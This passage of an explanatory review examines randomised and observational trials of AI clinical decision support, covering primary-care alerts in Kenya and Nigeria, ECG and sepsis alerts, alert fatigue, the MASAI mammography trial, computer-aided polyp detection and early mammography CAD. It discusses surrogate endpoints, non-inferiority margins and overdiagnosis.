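Fourteen days is also a short time to see a benefit. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, the boy might well have gone home and got over his cold, and the trial would probably have counted the visit as a success. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but treating high blood pressure and diabetes raises the same difficulty, because it mostly prevents illness years later.

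Another of the researchers, Alastair Denniston, adds in the University of Birmingham's account that many people who come to primary care have conditions that get better by themselves, so even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may barely change outcomes. Fourteen patients with AI and 17 without it were hospitalised or died. The reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

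### The earlier study of the same tool

Penda had already tried an almost identical version of AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda ran the study as a quality-improvement project, but it divided the clinicians at each clinic in a way equivalent to random allocation. OpenAI funded the study, helped write the paper and chose the 108 physicians who rated a sample of 5,666 visits.

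The raters found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. The paper's figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. Only about 38% of patients answered follow-up calls eight days after the visit, when 3.8% of patients with AI and 4.3% without it said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance.

More than half the treatment plans contained an error, but only about one patient in 25 still felt unwell. Many of the errors probably made no difference within a week. Some may not have been errors, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance about whether it contained one. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to quality. Those who received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medicine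 (12.3%), perhaps because they felt the clinician had taken them seriously.

The study also shows that the benefit depends on getting clinicians to respond. The software ran silently for the control group, so Penda could measure how often their visits would have ended with an unresolved red warning. In the first month, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the visible warnings had almost no effect. Penda then sped up the software, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the group that saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4%, which was not statistically significant, to 13%.

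The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason clinicians fully followed so few red alerts. It began four days after the earlier project ended, in the same network, so some control clinicians had probably used AI Consult already. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before it flagged them. The share of their visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. If former users kept avoiding those mistakes in the control arm, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

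Staff filed 12 safety reports during the project, seven of them from the AI group. In three of those seven, the software had given advice that might have prevented or reduced the harm if followed. One was about an infant with low oxygen who died after the software recommended oxygen, although it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings. In the control group, where nobody could see the software's warnings, a young adult with chest pain died after it had raised several red alerts.

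### Whether better notes mean better care

Both Kenyan studies assessed clinical quality from written notes. AI Consult reads those notes and prompts clinicians to add to them, and in the trial clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record. The tool may therefore improve the notes more than the care.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested feedback from a language model at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after seeing the model's feedback. A physician examined the same patient independently, gave the actual treatment, and later rated both of the health worker's plans without knowing which had AI help. Because of a labelling error, the ratings were properly randomised for only 491 of the patients.

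The feedback changed the diagnosis in 41% of the notes and the prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer than the originals to the plans these physicians had made. With AI, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have been negative, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they did not detect significantly more disease.

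The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Bean and colleagues found that members of the public also struggled to pick the good suggestions out of a chatbot's answers.

The patients in Kano did not receive the treatments in the health workers' plans, so the study could not show whether AI would have made them better. Its physicians could also have been wrong, but they could see and question the patients, while an academic reading the notes can't know what the health worker failed to ask. The improvement in the Kenyan notes is therefore weaker evidence of better care than it appears, although the tool, clinicians and patients in Kenya were different from those in Kano.

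### Alerts from electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Neural networks can detect patterns in it that doctors can't see, including signs that the heart is pumping weakly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes three randomised trials in which doctors received such findings.

| Trial | Patients | What the software warned of | Result |
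|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 2021 | 22,641 adults in US primary care | A weakly pumping heart | New diagnoses: 2.1% with AI, 1.6% without |
| Lin and colleagues, 2024 | 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan | A high risk of death | Deaths within 90 days: 3.6% with AI, 4.3% without |
| Tsai and colleagues, 2025 | 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan | A weakly pumping heart | New diagnoses: 1.5% with AI, 1.1% without; deaths within 30 days: 4.3% and 4.5% |

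Yao and colleagues randomised 120 care teams at 45 clinics. The software flagged 6% of patients in both arms, but only doctors in the AI arm saw the flags. The share of flagged patients for whom doctors ordered a heart ultrasound was over 11 percentage points higher in the AI arm. Doctors in that arm diagnosed a weak heart in 19.5% of flagged patients, compared with 14.5% in the control arm, or about three more diagnoses for every 1,000 patients tested.

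The flags led to scans and the scans led to diagnoses, but whether patients benefited depends on what happened after diagnosis. Effective drugs exist for weak hearts, so a new diagnosis is a better surrogate endpoint here than in many other diseases. But patients whom only the software finds may benefit less from these drugs than patients in the drug trials did.

In the trial by Tsai and colleagues, doctors ordered no more ultrasounds than usual but chose the patients better. The share of scans showing a weak heart rose from 20.2% to 34.2%, apparently because the doctors consulted cardiologists about more of the flagged patients. Deaths within 30 days did not change. The review rated the trial at high risk of bias because the researchers had redefined the primary endpoint and updated the trial's registration after data collection ended.

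Lin and colleagues' trial is the most encouraging. They randomised individual patients of 39 physicians and sent their physician a warning when the ECG suggested a high risk of death. The 0.7-percentage-point difference in mortality is about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. If the arms were the same size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.3 points, so the true effect could be very small.

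The benefit was concentrated among patients whose ECGs the software had classed as high-risk. Their risk of death was 31% lower with AI (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53–0.90). This result is more credible than most subgroup findings, which are often flukes, because the researchers had specified the analysis in advance. The warnings were also about these patients, so a real effect should show up mainly among them.

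Still, a 31% reduction is large for a message to achieve. A prediction that someone may die doesn't identify the problem or the treatment that would help, so the reduction must have come from what the physicians did next. Hospitals elsewhere would need to repeat the trial and record those actions to confirm the result and learn which responses to copy.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts could plausibly save lives, because patients with severe infections need antibiotics quickly. In 2017, Shimabukuro and colleagues published one of the first randomised trials of a machine-learning alert, with 142 intensive care patients at the University of California, San Francisco. About 21% of the control patients died in hospital, compared with 9% of those with the alert, a difference of ten deaths. In a trial this small, only a very large difference can reach statistical significance, so the true effect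 is probably much smaller.

Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested a sepsis warning in an American emergency department with 598 patients. The warning appeared in the record, and an automated message went to a pharmacist. Patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Sending the message to a pharmacist may have mattered as much as the prediction, since pharmacists could help get the antibiotics to the patient.

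In Thailand, Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) compared a machine-learning alert with a conventional rule-based one, which is a harder test than a comparison with no alert. They randomised shifts in an emergency department and analysed 574 patients with sepsis. With the machine-learning alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% with the rule-based alert, but the median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter.

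Both trials analysed patients with sepsis, so an alert could bias the results by leading doctors to diagnose mild cases they would otherwise have missed. Those patients would join the alert arm and make its results look better. The internal medicine review raises a related concern about the Thai trial, whose staff identified patients after the shift's assignment was known. Neither trial's main results show how many people without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics.

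The much larger SCREEN trial, published in *JAMA* in 2024, tested alerts based on a fixed rule rather than machine learning. It covered 60,055 patients on 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The software warned staff when a patient met at least two of three criteria, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Wards switched from silent to visible alerts in random order. After a visible alert, staff were more likely to test the patient's blood for lactate, a sign of severe illness, and about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

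This trial is stronger evidence that an alert can save lives than any of the smaller sepsis trials. Its design was stepped-wedge, though, so the result depends on how well the analysis adjusted for changes over time. The trial also suggests that a simple rule with a reliable response may be enough, and developers of more complicated models need to show that theirs do better.

### Alerts that didn't help, and one that may have done harm

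The INFANT trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2017, tested software that interprets a baby's heart rate during labour and alerts staff to worrying patterns. Researchers randomised 47,062 women in Britain and Ireland, all of whom had continuous monitoring. A poor outcome, such as stillbirth, early death or brain injury, occurred in 172 babies with the software and 171 without it, 0.7% of each group. The adjusted risk ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82–1.25).

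The Kenyan trial and INFANT both found no significant difference, but INFANT is much stronger evidence that the tool doesn't help. Its confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than about 18%, while the Kenyan trial's includes one of 45%. Midwives also watched the same heart-rate trace in INFANT's control arm, so the software could help only if it detected something they had missed or prompted them to act sooner.

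A 2021 trial in *The BMJ* by Perry Wilson of Yale and colleagues tested an alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. A fixed rule identified the condition from blood tests, and doctors saw a pop-up for a random half of 6,030 patients at six hospitals. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had got worse, needed dialysis or died.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of the others. These hospitals had only 765 of the patients, and splitting a trial by hospital makes a chance finding more likely, but the difference is too large to ignore. Alerts increased some recommended kidney care, but those changes did not seem to account for the deaths. An alert might lead a doctor to stop a drug the patient needs or give fluids the patient can't tolerate, but the trial did not establish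 that this happened.

The trial is also relevant to machine-learning alerts, because the possible harm arose after the rule had correctly detected a change in kidney function that had already occurred. A more accurate model would have sent doctors much the same message.

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who receive many alerts, most of them unimportant, tend to respond to fewer of them, including those that matter. This alert fatigue comes partly from overload, because each alert interrupts other work, and partly from experience. A nurse who has answered nine alerts and found every patient healthy has good reason to expect little from the tenth.

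Alert fatigue can make a more sensitive setting less useful. Suppose that at a high threshold a model raises 100 alerts, of which 40 are correct, and staff act on 60% of them. They treat 24 patients who need treatment. At a lower threshold the model raises 400 alerts, of which 60 are correct, but staff act on only 30%. They treat 18 patients who need treatment, six fewer than at the high threshold, even though the model finds 20 more.

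Silent trials and the usual calculation of net benefit do not capture how staff react to alerts, so hospitals have to monitor those reactions after the alerts go live.

Korom and colleagues describe how Penda changed the warnings in AI Consult. Early versions raised a red warning whenever a patient's history was incomplete. This was reasonable in theory but unworkable in a busy clinic, so the developers relaxed the rule. At one stage, acknowledging a red warning triggered another check of the half-written note, which could produce another red warning. The developers fixed this and limited pop-ups to serious problems. They also added a green tick to show that there was no warning, because clinicians had been waiting to see whether one would appear.

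Some alert fatigue remained. Clinicians complained about alerts whose advice kept changing, or that flagged an injection after the clinician had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't take tablets. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes versus 13.0, but in the later randomised trial it was 11 minutes in both arms.

The number of alerts each clinician receives may matter more than the share that are right. The internal medicine review describes a sepsis model used in two American emergency departments, where only about 20% of its alerts were right. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and nurses dismissed fewer than 6% without acknowledging them. Checking a few false alarms a month is a small burden, but nurses would soon start to ignore equally inaccurate alerts if they came every hour.

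### Certified software that saved time

Doctors can also ask software for advice instead of waiting for an alert. Prof. Valmed, a language model for doctors, has carried the European Union's CE mark, which allows its sale for medical use, since March 2025. Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial called ALLIANCE, which they posted as a preprint in August 2026. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway worked through three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases. Only about a quarter were rheumatologists.

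In the trial described in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), every physician first gave a diagnosis unaided and then revised it using either the Prof. Valmed software or their usual resources. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the usual resources. Physicians using the software took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

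The trial was too small to show that the two methods are equally accurate. With about 120 answers in each group, chance could produce a difference of about 12 percentage points in either direction. When the researchers counted a correct diagnosis anywhere in a physician's top three, the software group scored 49.2% and the other group 39.2%, a difference that chance could also explain.

Prof. Valmed alone was right 33.3% of the time, as often as the physicians who used it. The researchers found signs that physicians relied on it too much. Average confidence in the software group rose from 39% to 57%, while accuracy was still only 33%. Faster answers are useful if doctors can spend the saved time on patients, but a doctor who is too sure of a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one. The trial had no live patients, so it can't show which effect would be greater in a clinic.

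### The review of nine studies

For the internal medicine review, published in August 2026, reviewers tried to collect every study that compared a working AI decision-support tool with usual care in adult general medicine. From 852 search results, they kept nine studies, six of them randomised. One of the nine, Goh and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4, used written cases, so only eight tested a tool on real patients.

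The review concludes that AI consistently improves processes of care, such as the time to antibiotics and the number of new heart diagnoses. In Goh and colleagues' trial, however, GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but only Lin and colleagues' was randomised. The other three were observational, and included studies of the sepsis system TREWS and of Kaiser Permanente's alert for deteriorating patients. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for processes of care and low for outcomes that matter to patients.

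The review's rules also affect how favourable the evidence looks. They excluded fixed-rule alerts, obstetrics and closed intensive care units, and so left out SCREEN, INFANT, the kidney trial and Shimabukuro and colleagues' trial. The search ended on 31 May 2026, a few weeks before the Kenyan trial appeared. These exclusions are reasonable for a review of AI in internal medicine, but they remove three of the trials in which better information or more alerts did not clearly help patients, as well as the large SCREEN trial, which showed a benefit.

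An earlier review with broader inclusion criteria, *Role of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Yin, Ngiam and Teo, 2021), shows the same shortage of evidence about effects on patients. It found 51 studies of AI in clinical use from 2010 to May 2020, of which 33 measured effects on clinicians, 14 measured effects on patients and one measured costs.

None of the nine studies in the newer review included a full economic evaluation or specified harms in advance as an outcome. Only some discussed alert fatigue or unnecessary antibiotics. All nine came from the United States, Taiwan or Thailand, and none tested AI in the long-term care of diabetes, kidney disease or chronic lung disease, which make up much of the work of internal medicine.

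## Trials of AI in cancer screening

Most people who attend cancer screening feel well and have no cancer. When screening prevents a death, it usually does so years later, so researchers rely on surrogate endpoints, the simplest of which is the number of cancers found.

### Overdiagnosis and interval cancers

Suppose software finds ten more breast cancers among 10,000 women than radiologists would have found alone. Some of the ten women may live longer because treatment began earlier. Others would have learned of their cancer at the next screening, when treatment would have worked just as well. The rest are cases of overdiagnosis, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, define as finding slow cancers that would never cause symptoms or death. A woman with such a cancer gets surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, without benefit. Neither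 she nor her doctors can know this, because doctors treat nearly every cancer they find.

Survival after diagnosis doesn't reliably show whether screening helps patients live longer, because earlier diagnosis can increase it without lengthening life. For example, a woman who dies of breast cancer at 70 survives three years after a diagnosis at 67 and six years after a diagnosis at 64.

Interval cancers are a better guide. Doctors diagnose these cancers between a clear screening and the next one, often because the woman has noticed a lump. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. If the ten extra cancers were fast-growing, there should be about ten fewer interval cancers, but if all ten were harmless, the number would not change.

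A screening method can find more cancers without reducing interval cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give the example of tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. It finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but studies have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

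Interval cancers have limits as a surrogate too. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20–30% of these cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram, so even perfect reading might not prevent most of them. Counting interval cancers also misses any benefit from finding a dangerous cancer that would have taken three or four years to cause symptoms.

### How MASAI used the software

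The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place at four sites in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening between April 2021 and December 2022, 172 declined to take part. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading after technicians had taken the images.

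In the AI arm, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists displayed after reading the image without them. Radiologists were told to call back every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

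Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI risk score before they read each image, to make use of the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when the score was low and to look harder when it was high. The radiologists still often overruled the software, and called back only 38.9% of the women in the top-risk group.

The AI scores separated women well by how likely screening was to find cancer. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, screening found 244 cancers in the AI arm. Of these, 208 were in the 2,875 women with a score of 10, or about one cancer for every 14 women. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms.

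### Workload and detection

Having one radiologist read most mammograms could have led to missed cancers, so Lång and colleagues planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if the AI arm's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control arm. They did not measure reading time, but they estimated that one radiologist reading 50 mammograms an hour would have needed 4.6 months less for the AI arm's 40,000 women than for the control arm.

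*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for all participants in the trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the results on interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
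|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Called back but had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |

The AI arm needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms.

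Hernström and colleagues also examined the 76 extra cancers for signs of overdiagnosis. Of these, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, and each arm had three low-grade ductal cancers in situ. The AI arm had 21 more invasive cancers of the subtypes with a worse outlook, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grow slowly. The types of the extra cancers alone can't show how many of the women benefited.

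Randomisation should have given both arms about the same number of cancers at the start, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI arm. Chance may explain part of the gap, and the rest must reflect cancers still undiagnosed in the control arm. The control arm should catch up in later screening rounds if the software only found cancers sooner, but if the gap lasts for many years, some of those cancers were overdiagnosed.

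UK research put overdiagnosis at about 3.7% of the cancers found at screening, according to Allegretto in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*. That estimate covers all the cancers that ordinary screening finds, so it is a rough guide to the additional cancers that only AI-supported reading finds, where the proportion could be higher.

### Testing whether AI is not much worse

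MASAI's primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (ratio 0.88, 95% CI 0.65 to 1.18).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design suits a method with some other advantage, here saving radiologists' time. The researchers chose a margin of 20%, or a ratio of 1.20, which at the control arm's rate allows up to 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether 44% fewer readings justify that risk is a judgement, and a programme with plenty of radiologists might choose a smaller margin.

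A non-inferiority trial succeeds only if the whole confidence interval lies below the margin, so finding no significant difference would not have been enough for MASAI. A trial a tenth the size might have found 8 interval cancers in one arm and 9 in the other. The difference would not be significant, but the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from about 0.34 to 2.3, so the interval cancer rate with the new method could be more than twice as high. In the table, every result except MASAI's is invented.

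| Ratio of interval cancers (95% confidence interval) | Conclusion with a margin of 1.20 |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (0.60–0.94) | AI-supported reading is better |
| 0.88 (0.65–1.18), MASAI | It is not worse by 20% or more, and may be better, equal or slightly worse |
| 1.00 (0.75–1.33) | The trial is inconclusive |
| 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | It is worse, but by less than the margin |

MASAI passed narrowly. If both arms had had 93 interval cancers, the result would have been roughly the 1.00 in the table, and the trial would have failed. Even 84 interval cancers in the AI arm, instead of 82, would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21.

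### The 12% reduction in the headlines

AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents the interval cancer ratio of 0.88 as an established reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), citing *The Lancet*, reports that AI reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years after screening. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, refers to "significant decreases" in interval cancers.

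The decrease was not statistically significant. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute reduction as 0.21 per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The trial's researchers say in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, an earlier article by Hall, that the trial "was not powered to show superiority". A trial would need about 600,000 women per arm to detect a true reduction of this size, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

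The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. The AI arm had 75 invasive interval cancers and the control arm had 89. The counts were 38 and 48 for cancers larger than 2 centimetres, and 43 and 59 for the more aggressive subtypes. These groups overlap, so they aren't three separate findings. Even the largest difference, in the aggressive subtypes, corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.49 to 1.08, which includes 1.

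Gommers and colleagues found significantly higher sensitivity with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%). But they calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers, including interval cancers, so an overdiagnosed cancer raises it. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and there had been as many interval cancers in the AI arm as in the control arm (93), sensitivity with AI would still have been 78%.

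A modest reduction in interval cancers is still more likely than an increase, because the estimate is a 12% reduction and the software helped radiologists find more of the invasive cancers that could become interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the reduction non-significant, but takes the detection of small invasive cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is a reasonable guess, which later screening rounds can test.

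### What MASAI has not measured

MASAI has not shown whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". Even if she is right, the effect on deaths would be hard to detect. If the software really prevented 11 interval cancers, and a third of those women would otherwise have died of the disease, it would have prevented about four deaths among 53,000 women over many years.

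The published results cover one round of screening, in which the two arms had almost the same number of cancers at stage 2 or above, 73 with AI and 76 without. A second round could show whether the AI arm has fewer advanced cancers, which would be good evidence that earlier detection mattered. The researchers have not yet reported whether the saved time is worth the cost of the software.

Sweden calls back few women compared with other countries, and the trial used one make of mammography machine, one version of one program and mostly experienced radiologists. The researchers will keep the mammograms to test newer versions of the program on them. Such tests can show how a new version scores the images, but not how radiologists would respond to it.

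Other prospective studies mostly report how many cancers were detected. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. In a Korean study, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, adding AI raised detection by 13.8%. Detection was also higher with AI in Germany's much larger PRAIM study, which was not randomised.

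### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for cancer and for adenomas, growths in the bowel lining that can become cancerous over many years. They usually remove any adenomas they find, so finding more could prevent cancers.

The usual surrogate is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Gastrointestinal Tract Polyp Detection, Tracking, and Surveillance* describes an influential 2019 trial of more than 1,000 patients, in which software that highlighted possible polyps on the screen raised the rate from 20% to 29%.

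The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) summarises 44 such trials, with more than 30,000 patients, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. The detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without. Doctors found an average of 87 adenomas per 100 colonoscopies with the software and 65 without. Advanced adenomas, the large or abnormal-looking ones that are most likely to become cancer, rose only from 12 to 13, so about 21 of every 22 extra adenomas were not advanced. Doctors also found polyps with no potential to become cancer in 34.0% of patients with the software and 28.8% without.

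AI software does not improve detection in every colonoscopy trial. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which combines 48 trials, found relative gains of 15% to 26% for three leading products. But in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a trial with ten doctors with more than ten years' experience each, detection rates were 34.5% with the software and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,356 people in Taiwan, at centres where doctors already found many adenomas. Overall, colonoscopy with the software was non-inferior to colonoscopy without it. Detection rose significantly only among people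 who had already tested positive on a stool test, mainly because doctors found more tiny adenomas.

The adenoma detection rate serves as a surrogate for cancer prevention because patients of doctors with low rates are more likely to develop bowel cancer later. But a doctor who finds many adenomas unaided may also inspect the bowel more slowly and remove growths more completely. Software that points out more small adenomas doesn't give a doctor those habits, so raising the detection rate with software may prevent fewer cancers than the comparison between doctors suggests.

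### Projecting cancers from polyps

None of the 44 trials measured whether patients later developed cancer or died of it. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) links poor colonoscopy to cancers that appear after the examination. A trial of the software could count these cancers, which are the bowel's equivalent of interval cancers.

In *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the effect by simulating 100,000 people in their sixties over the ten years after a screening colonoscopy.

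| Per 100,000 people over ten years | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with bowel cancer | 824 | 713 |
| Had further colonoscopies for surveillance | 26,453 | 32,819 |

Doctors ask patients with adenomas to come back for further colonoscopies, so finding more small adenomas leads to more surveillance. In the model, 57 additional people enter surveillance for each cancer avoided. The number of cancers avoided is very uncertain, with an interval from 430 fewer cancers per 100,000 people to 210 more. Among people who had a colonoscopy because of a positive stool test, the software avoided only 50 cancers per 100,000, though it sent far fewer extra people to surveillance.

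The model can't be used to confirm that the detection rate is a good surrogate, because that is one of its assumptions. It uses the comparison between doctors to convert extra adenomas into avoided cancers, and this probably overstates the benefit. But small adenomas can take more than ten years to become cancer, so the model may leave out some later benefit. It also doesn't account for any loss of skill among endoscopists who come to rely on the software.

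A trial to check the projection would need about 100,000 people per arm, followed for ten years. Projected deaths are 13 per 10,000 people with the software and 15 without, and the trial would need more than half a million people per arm to check that difference.

### Three panels and the same evidence

In 2025, three expert panels used the same review of trials and the same model, and reached three different conclusions.

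The *BMJ* panel made a weak recommendation against routine use in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025). It judged the benefits small and uncertain, and extra surveillance likely to burden many patients. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against use in its *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025), citing very low certainty about the effects on cancers and deaths. However, it calls adenoma detection an important surrogate outcome in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour of use for people having colonoscopy for screening or to check for new polyps.

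The panels agreed that the evidence was weak but disagreed about what a well-informed patient would want. Both had to guess, since the *BMJ* panel found no relevant studies of patients' preferences about the software, according to the ESGE. The *BMJ* panel gave more weight to avoiding repeat colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis, while the ESGE majority gave more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer.

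The makeup of the panels may have influenced these guesses. The *BMJ* panel had three patients, 11 healthcare providers and seven methodologists. The ESGE chose its panel from members with expertise in colonoscopy, and only those without financial ties to the software could vote.

The choice depends on how much extra surveillance a patient would accept to avoid a cancer, an exchange rate like the one in net benefit. If the model is right, patients who would accept a 57-in-100,000 chance of extra surveillance to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of cancer should want the software, but those who would accept only a 30-in-100,000 chance should not. Studies of patients' preferences could estimate this rate much sooner than a ten-year trial could measure the effect on cancers.

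## Observational studies of AI in routine care

Trials of screening software usually end years before the deaths it is meant to prevent would occur, and they follow clinicians who agreed to take part. Once hospitals have installed a tool, researchers can study many more patients over a longer time by comparing those whose clinicians used it with those whose clinicians did not. In such an observational study, who gets the tool depends on the hospital, the doctor or the date rather than on chance, and any of these may be linked to how well the patients would have done anyway.

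### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks spots on a mammogram that might be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs further tests. The FDA approved it in 1998, long before the deep-learning systems that MASAI tested. In 2001, radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. The next year Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

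Reader studies had suggested that computer-aided detection could help radiologists find more cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom later had interval cancers. The radiologists detected the cancer in 42.1% of readings with CAD and 32.2% without it. With CAD, they also called back more of the women who had no cancer (23.9% compared with 16.9%).

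In April 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that computer-aided detection (CAD) had not made radiologists more accurate in practice. The team linked mammograms from 43 centres in three states to cancer registries. At the seven centres that started using CAD during the study, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by a fifth, but radiologists found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms (4.15 before and 4.20 after). Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women at these centres had cancer after the change, so chance could explain that gain.

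A year later, a group led by Gromet came to the opposite conclusion. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, the group found that CAD raised a single radiologist's sensitivity and only slightly increased the number of women called back. Gromet argued that most practices could not afford a second radiologist and that CAD offered a comparable benefit.

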